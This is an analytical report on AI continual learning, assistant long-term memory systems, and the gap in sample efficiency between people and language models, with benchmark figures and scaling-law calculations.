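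The exam has no run with the agent's history erased, so it cannot provide a normalized gain. The paper acknowledges that measuring the value of retained knowledge would take a matched run that resets the agent before every ladder. That run would isolate only what the agent carries between ladders. Testing the links within a ladder would require a reset before each level. The best system might have passed almost as many levels without remembering anything from earlier ladders. The 5.3 points also don't measure learning by themselves, because some systems would have passed on a second try without feedback.

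Changes from one level to the next are just as hard to interpret. To pass a level, an agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, and the average checklist grows from 19 items at level 1 to 37 at level 5. If a system had an independent 98 percent chance of satisfying each item, it would pass about 68 percent of 19-item levels but only 47 percent of 37-item ones, so its scores would fall even if it forgot nothing. Pass rates can also rise without any learning, because the ladders still in progress at level 4 are the ones that suited the system best. This could explain why, in the second run, the median system passed level 2 on 55 percent of the ladders where it had passed level 1, but level 5 on 80 percent of those where it had passed level 4.

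The scores measure how well a complete system handles a chain of realistic assignments. A system that finishes fewer than a quarter of the ladders can't yet dependably replace the people who do those jobs, whether or not the cause is a failure to learn. The software around the model also makes a large difference. With the same six models and a retry allowed, an agent program called Hermes-Agent passed 28.2 percent of levels on average, while another called OpenClaw passed 16.8 percent. Without a baseline, we can't tell whether Hermes-Agent remembers more or is just better at each assignment.

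The paper also defines five tiers of continual learning, each of which includes the abilities of the ones before it:

- **T1:** Fixed rules decide what the agent learns from and what it keeps.
- **T2:** The agent makes those decisions itself within one family of tasks.
- **T3:** It adapts its way of learning to unfamiliar fields without a new procedure designed by people.
- **T4:** It designs and checks its own investigations of a research problem that someone else has set.
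- **T5:** It chooses the research problems as well.

According to the paper, products such as Claude Cowork and Codex provide the basis for T1 and show early signs of T2. This is a judgment about their memory and skill features, and no exam score corresponds to a tier. Patel's milestone of learning any white-collar job as easily as a person would require something like T3. T4 and T5 are closer to autonomous scientific discovery.

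### How learning goes wrong

Asawa and colleagues report that systems in the database task often formed a wrong belief early and kept it even after feedback showed that their answers were incorrect. This failure is especially harmful after the database changes, when beliefs that used to be right also need correcting.

Systems also made the opposite mistake of giving too much weight to the latest result. In the sales task, one agent concluded that its forecast for a king-size bed frame in New York had been too high, so it predicted sales of about 228 a year for the next five years. One round later it concluded that its forecast had been too low, and predicted a rise from 321 to 580. Its overall score had barely changed between the two forecasts, from 0.945 to 0.936. The growth rates in this task are constant, so an agent that combined evidence from every year would not have changed its forecast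 so much.

Other systems had the right information but failed to use it. In the fifteenth dataset of the disease task, 28 of the 36 patient groups depended on traits that the dataset did not record. One agent had seen data on those traits in earlier studies, but it assumed the groups belonged to another study and gave them all the same survival rates. It scored 0.005, almost exactly what it would have scored by reporting the average for everyone.

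A system can also save lessons that are too narrow to reuse. Guan and colleagues found that GPT-4o, the weakest model they tested, built up a larger library of skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used it less. Each entry tended to fit one task, so the library grew without becoming much more helpful. Rules can also be too broad. Tablan and colleagues note that a rule general enough to help another model can misfire in a situation that only looks similar.

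More storage would not fix most of these errors, because the agents already had the evidence they needed. The difficulty was judging how far to trust it and when it applied. Asawa and colleagues capture part of the problem with a simple measurement. They separate an agent's gain on the first item after a change in conditions, when it has only older knowledge to go on, from its gain on later items, when it has had fresh feedback. GPT-5.4 with plain context showed almost no gain on the first item. It adapted within each new phase but carried little from one to the next.

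### What the tests leave out

None of these tests follows an agent through months of work for one employer. Continual Learning Exam gives the agent only five assignments per job, and the database task ends after 40 questions. The furniture task spans 12 simulated years, but the agent submits only 12 forecasts. A new employee's first six months would include far more tasks, along with unwritten preferences and vague feedback, such as a manager's lack of enthusiasm.

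All five studies also kept the models' weights fixed. Asawa and colleagues allow methods that change the weights but had not yet tested any, so the weak results for memory systems provide little evidence of how well such methods would work. Their figures cover only models released by April 2026.

Specialists checked the tasks in Asawa and colleagues' benchmark and wrote those in *Continual Learning Exam*, but neither paper reports how much a person improves over the same sequence of tasks. Without that measurement, we can't tell whether a gain of 25 percent is close to what a capable new employee would manage or far below it.

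## Long-term memory in AI assistants

An assistant can have a good long-term memory without learning on the job. An example in OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which describes ChatGPT's 2026 memory system, shows the difference. A user asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure with an underwater photography setup. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it looks up the user's camera, housing and two kinds of flash from earlier chats and recommends a particular trigger.

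The personalized answer is much more useful, but the model contains no more information about underwater photography than before. A shop assistant who had served a hundred divers would also have learned which questions to ask and which products customers tend to return.

ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini all remember users by saving information outside the model. OpenAI and Google may also train later models on people's chats, depending on the account type and settings. That training changes a model that everyone shares, and the assistants don't rely on it to remember details about individual users.

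### How the products developed

OpenAI launched memory in ChatGPT in April 2024 as a list of saved facts. ChatGPT added to the list during conversations, usually only after a strong cue, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that reviews past chats and selects what to remember. iClarified's *OpenAI Launches Dreaming V3 Memory System for ChatGPT* (2026) reported that a rebuilt version began reaching paying users in the US on June 4, 2026.

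The software developer Simon Willison examined an early version of Claude's memory and found that it could search old chats but stored no profile. Anthropic later added a summary of the user's conversations, which Claude updated every 24 hours. By September 2026, Anthropic had moved most users to a new design in which Claude saves separate topics during a conversation, as described in its *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

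Gemini began using past chats for subscribers in 2025 and for free users outside Europe in February 2026, according to 9to5Google (2026). In January 2026, Google launched Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search data. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, says it helped him at a tire shop when he didn't know his minivan's tire size. Gemini's voice mode had memory by June, and in November Google added a summary that users can read and edit.

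OpenAI changed ChatGPT's memory from a list of separate facts to a summary that the system keeps rewriting, while Anthropic changed Claude's from a summary to separate topics. A list is easy to inspect and correct, but its entries go out of date one by one. A summary can change as the user's life changes, but it may leave things out. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* also warns that the summary users see doesn't include everything the system can draw on.

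### From a remark to an answer

Suppose a user mentions that a project deadline has moved to September. To use this information a month later, the assistant must save it, keep it accurate, find it again and put it in the context window with the user's new request.

Claude can save a new deadline without being asked. By default it doesn't save information about sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics, though users can change this. It never saves some kinds of information, including government ID numbers and immigration status. ChatGPT also keeps only some of what users tell it. OpenAI compares ChatGPT's original memory feature to a person who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

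An assistant can also form a false memory by drawing the wrong conclusion from a true record. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists errors that Google knows Gemini can make. Gemini may conclude from a receipt for concert tickets that a user likes heavy metal, when the tickets were a birthday present for the user's brother. It may also recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned the next day, because it treats a purchase as final. Anthropic points out that correcting a memory once fixes every later conversation, so a false memory can presumably spoil every later conversation until somebody notices it.

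A correct memory can become outdated. In OpenAI's example, a user who has come home from Singapore asks for takeout that is still open, and ChatGPT recommends restaurants in Singapore. Dreaming is meant to prevent this by changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Dates make such updates fairly easy, but nothing in an old note about a wedding anniversary shows that the couple has since divorced. Venkatachary gives the example of Gemini suggesting an anniversary dinner with a former partner.

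Claude searches past chats and adds the relevant passages to the current conversation. Willison found that it had one tool for searching by subject and another for fetching recent chats. Gemini also uses dense retrieval, which compares passages by meaning, so a search for a project's due date could find a message that says "we have until September". ChatGPT searches its memory only when it predicts that the results will improve the answer.

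These searches can miss things. Gemini may find only a fraction of the previous month's activities when asked to summarize them. Claude also limits searches within a project to that project's conversations, which keeps clients' work separate but means the search can't find relevant remarks made elsewhere.

Finally, the retrieved information has to fit in the context window. Gemini 3 can take in 1 million tokens, but a user's emails and photos often amount to many times that. Google's solution, "context packing", selects and condenses what seems relevant to the request.

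A remembered fact that reaches the context window can influence the answer too much. Venkatachary describes a coffee lover who asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops. Another user, who has a marathon coming up, asks what socks to buy and hears only about running socks. Both memories are accurate, so checking the memory store for errors wouldn't reveal the problem.

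### When the context window fills

A single long session can fill the context window. When this happens, coding agents replace the earlier part of the session with a summary, which is called compaction. According to Patel's June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Claude Code did this about every 30 minutes, and compaction lost the reason for his optimization.

The optimized code was still in the file. But fast code often looks odd, and a model that has lost the explanation for it may reasonably decide to tidy it up. When the model writes the summary, the decision is settled and the explanation seems like background, and it becomes important only later, when the model is about to change that code.

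Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. As an illustration, if each summary kept 90 percent of the details that would matter later, only about 35 percent would remain after ten rounds. A real system can recover some details by rereading its files, but not those that existed only in the conversation and were left out of a summary.

Keeping the full conversation and letting the agent search it would preserve the detail. But an agent that sees only untidy code may not suspect that an explanation exists, so it may not search. Testers could check for this by explaining an unusual choice early in a session, forcing a compaction, and then assigning a task whose obvious solution would undo that choice. Asking the agent to recall the explanation would be a much easier test, because the agent would know from the question what to look for.

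### How testers measure recall

The definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues splits its 10 points for long-term memory storage into three parts. Four points cover associations, such as linking a name to a face or applying a formatting standard that the user explained earlier in the week. Three cover the gist of stories, films and events, and three cover exact recall of, for example, an address, a grocery list or the layout of a design. The sample requests refer to something from earlier that day, the day before or the previous weekend. Holding a list in mind for a moment counts as working memory.

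GPT-5's zero covers all three parts, since a model with fixed weights and a fresh context window has nowhere to store an address it was given the day before. But when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, ChatGPT already had saved memories and the first version of dreaming, so it could carry some facts from one chat to the next. The zero therefore makes more sense as a score for the model than for the product, and whether external memory should count is a separate dispute. Saved notes would not have been enough for every task, since a line of text saying that a user had shown ChatGPT a design would not let it redraw the design.

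LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two public benchmarks from 2024, each use a fixed set of questions to test recall of conversations spread over many sessions. Language models generated much of the text in both. Some of LongMemEval's 500 questions require combining information from several sessions or using a fact that replaced an older one. Others are about things the user never mentioned, and the correct response is to say so.

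Both tests are short by current standards. LoCoMo's conversations average about 9,000 tokens, and the histories in LongMemEval's standard version run to about 115,000. A model with a context window of 1 million tokens can read either in full, without deciding what to save or searching for it later, so a high score may reflect careful reading more than memory. Most of the questions also ask for the information directly, so they reveal little about whether an assistant would use it without a reminder.

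OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT recalls facts about the user, follows their preferences and stays accurate over time. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's scores. The last column, calculated from them, shows how much of the 2025 shortfall had disappeared by 2026.

| Goal | 2025 | 2026 | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
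| Recalling facts | 67.9% | 82.8% | 46% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% | 36% |
| Staying accurate over time | 52.2% | 75.1% | 48% |

These are large gains for one year, but OpenAI wrote the tests and graded its own product. If the 2026 version ran on a better model, some of the improvement may have come from that. A test that rewards ChatGPT for using a relevant memory also won't detect the coffee-shop problem unless it includes requests that are best answered without using stored memories.

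### What would count as a memory milestone

"An assistant that remembers its users" would be a poor milestone, because ChatGPT arguably reached it in April 2024, more than a year before both Patel and Hendrycks et al. described memory as a serious gap. A more useful standard is what an employer would expect of a human assistant after a year on the job. The thresholds below are suggestions.

| Criterion | Suggested standard | Products in late 2026 |
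|---|---|---|
| Time span | Recalls a fact a year after hearing it once | Plausible for simple facts |
| Volume | Can use anything from a year of work | Enough storage, incomplete recall |
| Accuracy | Answers 95 percent of questions correctly, and admits when it was never told | Not met |
| Updating | Needs only one correction | Not met reliably |
| Forgetting | Removes a fact everywhere after one request | Not met |
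| Unprompted use | Uses relevant facts without a reminder and ignores the rest | Partly met |

The products can keep information for long periods. OpenAI designed its new system for use over several years, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes context built up over months. It is less clear whether an assistant can still find a passing remark after a year.

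OpenAI sets no separate limit on how much chat history ChatGPT can refer to, so storage space isn't the main obstacle to remembering long histories. Someone who exchanges 20,000 words with an assistant on each of 250 working days accumulates 5 million words a year, or roughly 6.7 million tokens. That is nearly seven times what can fit in Gemini 3's context window, so the assistant must select which parts to use. Gemini's partial summaries of a single month suggest that this selection is still unreliable.

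A recall score of 82.8 percent can also mean frequent failure on tasks that depend on several facts. If an assistant had an 82.8 percent chance of recalling each fact, independently of the others, it would recall all five facts needed for a task only about 39 percent of the time. At 99 percent per fact, it would recall all five about 95 percent of the time.

Updating stored memories is the skill that has improved the most on OpenAI's tests, but ChatGPT still fails at it about a quarter of the time. Google admits that Gemini sometimes overlooks corrections. For example, a user may say, "I don't usually eat steak," and get a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

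Making an assistant forget a fact is difficult because the fact may be stored in several places. To remove something from ChatGPT, a user must delete the saved memory, the chat it came from and any copies in files or connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the fact up but doesn't delete the source. Claude will change or forget a memory on request. Deleting a Claude chat used to delete the memories made from it, but no longer does. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* explains that switching off Gemini's memory stops it from saving new facts but doesn't delete the old ones. For information from a connected app, Google tells users to delete the chats that mention it and disconnect the app. These steps are tedious, but removing a fact from a model's weights is harder.

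Unprompted use of memory is closest to what people value in a colleague. The tests by Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to apply a user's preferences "consistently and unprompted over time". ChatGPT can now suggest vegetarian meals to someone who mentioned being vegetarian in an earlier chat. ChatGPT's score for following preferences rose from 55.3 to 71.3 percent in a year. A fair test would pair each such request with one like the trip to Australia, and credit an assistant only if it got both right.

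## Sample efficiency in people and models

Debates about sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs, often mix up the data used to pretrain a model, the data needed to add a skill afterwards, and the examples needed within one session. A model can look a million times less efficient than a person when judged on pretraining data, but about as efficient when judged within a session.

| Quantity | Models | People |
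|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens | About 200 million words by adulthood |
| Data to add a skill | Work by hundreds of experts, with hundreds or thousands of attempts at each practice task | A course and some exercises |
| Examples within a session | Often one or a few | Often one or a few |

The model figures for pretraining and added skills come from Patel's June 2026 essay on sample efficiency. He describes job listings for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files and lawyers who write realistic securities filings, so that models can practise on the results. A student, by comparison, might do a textbook problem once or twice.

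According to a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a model shown one example of a new notation will often pick it up within the session. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, from August 2025, is more doubtful, suggesting that examples in the prompt may only help a model recall ideas it learned in training. It cited models' struggles with ARC puzzles as evidence, but models can now solve many of these puzzles from a few examples.

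A model loses a lesson held only in its context window when the window is cleared, so learning on the job depends mostly on how much data it takes to train a skill into the weights. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that one session often gives a person enough to learn from but is too little data to train a model's weights.

### Checking the comparison

Patel assumes that a person hears or reads 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years, at 15 waking hours a day, that comes to about 197 million words. The ratio depends on which model he has in mind.

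| Training data | Ratio to 200 million words |
|---|---|
| 10 trillion tokens | 50,000 |
| 15 trillion (Llama 3.1) | 75,000 |
| 40 trillion (Llama 4 Scout) | 200,000 |
| 100 trillion | 500,000 |
| 200 trillion | 1 million |

His "close to a million fold" is therefore near the top of his own range. He also counts each word as one token, but a word is usually about one and a third tokens, so every ratio should be a quarter lower. But the figure of 2,000 words an hour may be too high. It implies 11 million words a year, whereas a study that the LessWrong post cites found that young children hear a few million a year from adults. Using a lower word count for people would make the gap two or three times wider.

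The post estimates that a 12-year-old has encountered 100 million words, four orders of magnitude fewer than a frontier model. But its figures for training data, 15 to 40 trillion tokens, imply a gap of slightly more than five orders of magnitude. Counting words alone, the model is trained on at least tens of thousands of times as much language as the child encounters.

### Why a larger model would not be enough

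Larger networks learn more from each example, and the brain is larger than any current model. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, compared with roughly 5 trillion weights in a frontier model. But he argues from a short calculation that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's model Chinchilla, trained over 400 models to find the best balance between size and data. Its scaling law is

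L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts unseen text. N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and data, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experimental results.

The computing power for training is roughly proportional to N × D. At the best split of a fixed budget, increasing N by 1 percent must help exactly as much as increasing D by 1 percent, or the developer could do better by shifting the balance. That condition is

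α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two add up to (1 + β/α)·B/D^β. With infinitely many weights the size term disappears. The data term can then grow to equal the old total without making the loss any worse, so a smaller amount of data D′ will do:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α)·B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With Chinchilla's α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is 1.82 to the power 3.57, or about 8.5. A model 20 times larger, matching Patel's estimate for the brain, would need only about 4.5 times less data.

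Other researchers have re-estimated the constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the original data from a published chart and found that the fitting software had stopped too early. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted the law to two newer sets of training runs, Farseer and SK-Grid. They also tried a version that raises the sum of the size and data terms to a power k, so that size and data interact. The power cancels out of the derivation, leaving the same formula with different constants.

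| Fit | α | β | Data saved by infinite size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, original form, Farseer | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 times |
| Videau and colleagues, original form, SK-Grid | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, with interaction, Farseer | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
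| Videau and colleagues, with interaction, SK-Grid | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

The result also does not seem to depend on how researchers count a model's weights. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Chinchilla's key results hold under three ways of counting them.

The assumption that the starting model is compute-optimal matters much more. To keep a model cheap to run, developers make it small and train it on far more data, sometimes 2,000 tokens per weight instead of Chinchilla's 20. Such a model uses extra data to make up for its size, so replacing it with an infinitely large one would save more data. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the saving rises from 7 times to about 160 times, still far below 50,000. Patel's frontier model, with 5 trillion weights and perhaps 100 trillion tokens, is close to 20 tokens per weight, so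 his smaller figure suits his example.

The formula also extrapolates to models far larger than their data would normally justify. Videau and colleagues found that the original form of the law is least accurate when model size and data are most out of balance, which is the case Patel's argument depends on. Adding their interaction term makes the predictions for those cases more accurate and still doesn't support the case for size, but none of their runs came close to infinite size.

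Loss is also a flawed yardstick because a child learns to reason without ever reaching the loss in the formula. According to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the differences between brains and artificial networks, even the small GPT-2 appears to predict the next token better than people do. Patel's calculation is good evidence that making current models larger won't let them reach today's loss with only as much text as a child reads. But it doesn't show how low the loss must be for a model to reason as well as the child.

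### What people know before they start

The LessWrong post argues that most of the gap between people and models disappears in a fair comparison. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent about 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do, while a network often starts from random weights. In the post's terms, the teenager has strong priors, or expectations about how the world works that rule out most wrong answers in advance.

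*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much such expectations help players. The researchers built a game in which the player must collect a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They told players to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, but did not explain the goal. They then disguised parts of the game without changing its structure, and had 120 new people play each version.

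| Version | Average time | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Background looks like ladders and platforms | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading objects, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
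| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues about objects hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of the 120 players did so in the version with plain blocks. When the researchers hid all the visual cues, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The average of 20 minutes therefore probably understates the difficulty.

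Familiar cues therefore made people about eleven times faster at this game. The game was too hard for the learning algorithms of the time, so the experiment is less useful for judging how much of the gap between people and machines those cues explain. Dubey and colleagues compared the two on a simpler game. People needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal graphics and 6,500 with disguised ones, while a reinforcement learning agent needed about 4 million with either. Hiding the cues cut the ratio between agent and human key presses from roughly 1,300 to 600, so priors of the kind the researchers removed account for only a factor of about two. The remaining factor of 600 is not a pure measure of how well people learn, because the players still knew about gravity and arrow keys.

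Evolution is another possible source of priors. Patel replies that the genome, at about 3 gigabytes, is too small to store the weights of a trained network, which take up terabytes. The genome is actually closer to 0.75 gigabytes, because each of its 3 billion letters carries two bits, and this slightly strengthens his point. But a short rule can still supply a useful prior. In an experiment described in the LessWrong post, Lee and colleagues first trained a language model on 160 million tokens of patterns made by simple computer-generated rules. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. This is a real gain from very little information, but it is small compared with the gap between people and models.

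Patel has a better reply, which is that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, while a pretrained model still needs data from large amounts of expert work for each new skill. Pretraining has already given the model its equivalent of a childhood, so a lack of general knowledge no longer explains the difference.

### Sight, sound and deafblind people

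Children also take in sights and sounds, which a word count leaves out. Patel estimates that their senses supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. By that estimate, a model trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens would have received 100 to 10,000 times as much data as a person, rather than 50,000 times or more.

The LessWrong post counts bits instead, and by this measure a 12-year-old has received 15 times as much data as a model trained on 40 trillion tokens of text. It assumes that an optic nerve has 1 million fibres, each carrying about 10 bits per second, then multiplies by 1.2 to include the second eye and by the 200 million seconds a child has been awake by age 12. The product is 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. The model's text, at 4 bits per token, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits.

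*Catapulting* objects that the raw number of bits people receive means little, since most of what they see is repetitive. Someone who looks at a computer screen for an hour receives an enormous number of bits and learns little from nearly all of them. Byrnes adds that a fair comparison would also have to count the images in a model's training data.

The evidence from disabled people is harder to rebut. Byrnes writes that people born blind, and deafblind people, are basically as smart and competent as anyone else, except where the missing sense is directly relevant. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* more cautiously claims that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. None of these writers cites a study, and "deafblind" covers people who lost their sight and hearing at very different ages.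 Even so, many blind people reason well without the visual data behind the post's factor of 15.

Blind and deafblind people are good evidence that intelligence doesn't need huge amounts of sensory data, but they still learn from far more than words, so their case doesn't restore the factor of 50,000. Byrnes estimates, without having checked, that sight and hearing make up over 99.5 percent of sensory data. If so, a deafblind 12-year-old has received roughly 1.2 × 10¹³ bits, mostly through touch and movement, which is about a thirteenth of the amount in the text corpus. Nobody knows how much of this sensory data is useful.

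### Imagined practice and a fairer driving test

A learner can also practise by building an internal simulation of the world and trying out actions there, as in model-based reinforcement learning. EfficientZero V2, an agent of this kind, played 26 Atari games for about two hours each and beat the human benchmark on 15 of them. It did very badly at some games that require long exploration, scoring 100 on Private Eye, where people score about 70,000. The LessWrong post predicts that language models will need much less real data once they can practise this way, but more computation.

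Byrnes thinks imagined practice should be included in the count. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board game program, trained on 40 million games, and he thinks that number would still matter even if only a hundred of them had to take place outside the program. A person who replays a memory misses new sensory input, so mental practice takes the place of new experience instead of adding to it. He accepts that an engineer with plenty of computing power and little data should count real data. Forecasters who ask whether AI could learn a job are in the engineer's position, so the post's way of counting suits them better, while Byrnes's is better for judging how close current algorithms are to the brain.

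He also proposes a fair version of the driving comparison, in which a general learning algorithm spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then gets 30 hours in a car. He argues that no existing algorithm would become a competent driver this way. If one could, he reasons, somebody would have done it already, because this approach would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

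The post's author partly agrees that ideas are missing, but thinks the models are also too small. The computer in a Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion compressed weights, over a thousand times fewer than the brain has synapses. The author gives a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn from about two years of varied driving to drive as well as a person. Two years of driving is far less than billions of miles, but it is still several hundred times longer than 30 hours.

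### How little a pass or a fail teaches

Developers now add many skills through reinforcement learning, which gives a model very little to learn from. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, estimates how little it provides.

In pretraining, a model learns from every token. Identifying one token out of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information. This falls to 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is, and to about 3 bits once it has learned enough to predict the next token well from context. In reinforcement learning on tasks with a pass or fail result, the model receives at most one bit after a long chain of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 used roughly 12,000 to 23,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition. At that length, a pass or fail result provides less than 0.0001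 bits per token. A task that takes a million tokens provides at most a millionth of a bit per token.

Dividing 3 bits by these figures gives a ratio of 30,000 for the shorter tasks and 3 million for the longer ones. The figures assume that each result carries one bit, which is the maximum and requires the model to succeed half the time. If it succeeds nine times out of ten, the average result carries only about 0.47 bits because the outcome is usually predictable.

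Ord calls these figures ceilings, and a model may learn much less than they allow. He checks his pretraining figure against GPT-4, whose weights could hold about 3 bits per training token by his estimates of its size and training data. Llama 3 70B could hold only 0.075 bits per token, so it can't retain most of the information in its training text. The gap in what models retain is probably smaller than the ratio of the ceilings.

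The bits also differ in value, since it is almost always useful to know whether a program worked and rarely useful to know the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Patel thinks this is an advantage for continual learning, because reinforcement learning changes only what affected the result and is less likely to overwrite other knowledge. Developers can also help a model learn more from each attempt by giving partial credit, or by using a copy of the model with the lessons in its context window as a teacher, as O'Neill and colleagues did.

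Ord thinks the main drawback of relying on reinforcement learning will be narrower improvement. Pretraining on the whole internet improved models at thousands of things nobody had planned, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics. He hypothesizes that reinforcement learning will mostly improve the skills developers choose to train.

### Skills that cannot be rehearsed

Suppose a skill takes 10,000 bits to learn and each attempt provides one bit. 10,000 copies of a model could learn it in an afternoon if each attempt takes two hours in a simulator. If each attempt is a month-long project, learning the skill takes 833 years of work, and the developer must find 10,000 such projects. Second Thoughts calls learning one bit per month a slow way to make progress.

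Patel calls a domain "grindable" if many copies of a model can practise on identical, repeatable versions of it. Coding is grindable, but winning elections, arguing court cases and building a company are not, because each attempt happens in the real world and may take years to succeed or fail. Nobody can rerun the 1948 Texas Senate race a thousand times with one speech changed to see whether the speech mattered. A learner in such a domain must learn from a few ambiguous experiences, so Patel concludes that AI cannot master these skills without better sample efficiency.

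AI companies hope to get around this by training models on enough simulated tasks that they learn general skills, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, and can apply them to politics or business within the context window. Patel calls whether this will work an open question. As evidence against it, he cites Amodei's remark that models trained on short contexts may perform worse on long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. He also discusses letting a model build its own simulation of a workplace and practise there, but a simulated electorate is much harder to get right than a simulated Atari game.

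His examples overstate how well people learn from experience. Lyndon Johnson and Sam Walton stand out among the many politicians and shopkeepers who had similar experience but learned less from it or had worse luck. An ordinary campaign manager would be a fairer standard for an AI, which could study the records of thousands of past campaigns. But those records don't show what would have happened under a different strategy, and they omit much of the relevant knowledge.

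AI could still do much of people's work despite poor sample efficiency, since one expensive training run can serve billions of sessions. The LessWrong post argues that even a permanent hundredfold disadvantage would not prevent rapid automation. People would keep the jobs where collecting training data costs more than their wages and where the work changes faster than developers can retrain a model.

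### Measured progress and what would close the gap

Patel bases his doubts about progress in sample efficiency partly on an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He argues that competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers but can't copy training methods that way, so data must account for most of the progress. The inference is weak, because competitors can also learn training methods from published research, hire people who know them, or rediscover them.

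Direct measurements show gains in sample efficiency at a small scale. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited training data to 200 million tokens, also Patel's figure for a human childhood, but set no limit on computing power. With the standard method, repeating the text too often or enlarging the model too far made the results worse, because the model memorised its training text. The researchers fixed this by using up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which steadily pulls the model's weights towards zero. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions.

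Extrapolating to infinitely many models of infinite size, they estimate that the combination needs 5.17 times less data than the standard method. The trained models can then be replaced with one that takes less compute to run, since a single model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83 percent of the group's advantage. The researchers also tested their approach for adding a skill. A group of models trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematics did better than a model given the usual training on all 73 billion, and they put the data saving at 17.5 times.

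Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (March 2026) reported a larger saving in training data, only a few weeks into an open contest that allowed 100 million tokens and unlimited computing time. Ten models with 1.8 billion weights each, working together, matched what a standard model would learn from 1 billion tokens.

These gains are far too small to close the gap between models and people. Repeating a dataset four times helps almost as much as having four times the data. Multiplying that factor of four by Chinchilla's 8.5 for an infinitely large model and the 5.17 from Kim and colleagues gives about 175, but the three gains overlap, so the real total is lower. The models in these experiments also only match models trained on about a billion tokens, which are far less capable than an adult.

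A convincing result for pretraining would be a model that starts from random weights, trains on no more than a billion tokens and reasons as well as one trained on trillions. The test should supply the facts needed to answer it, because nobody learns all of medicine from a billion words. Text written by a stronger model should also count toward the limit, because otherwise the new model could benefit indirectly from the trillions of tokens used to train the stronger one.

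To compare how people and models learn additional skills, testers could invent a programming language and teach it to both from the same textbook, with the same exercises and the same comments on their mistakes. A week later, both would try to solve new problems without the book, and the model would start in a fresh session. If the model did as well as the people across a dozen invented skills, it would have the ability that Patel says is missing, however much pretraining it had needed. Testers should also report how much computing power the model used to learn, since a model that needs a data centre for a month to learn what a student learns in a weekend would not replace many employees.

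Forecasters who agree with Greenblatt that the gap is one of degree need to know how fast it is shrinking more than they need any single result. A 50,000-fold gap that shrank tenfold every year would close in less than five years, while one that halved every year would last almost sixteen. The tenfold gain in the Slowrun contest came within weeks, but entrants in a new contest usually find the easy improvements first, and nobody has yet shown a gain of that size on the trillions of tokens that frontier models use.

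## Solving unfamiliar problems

A problem can be new to a solver in different ways. It can be a new instance of a known type, such as another quadratic equation for someone who has solved a hundred, and then the usual method works. It can be a new type of problem, such as a puzzle with a rule unlike any the solver has practised, and then the solver has to find a method. Some problems, such as open questions in mathematics, are new to everyone because nobody knows the answer.

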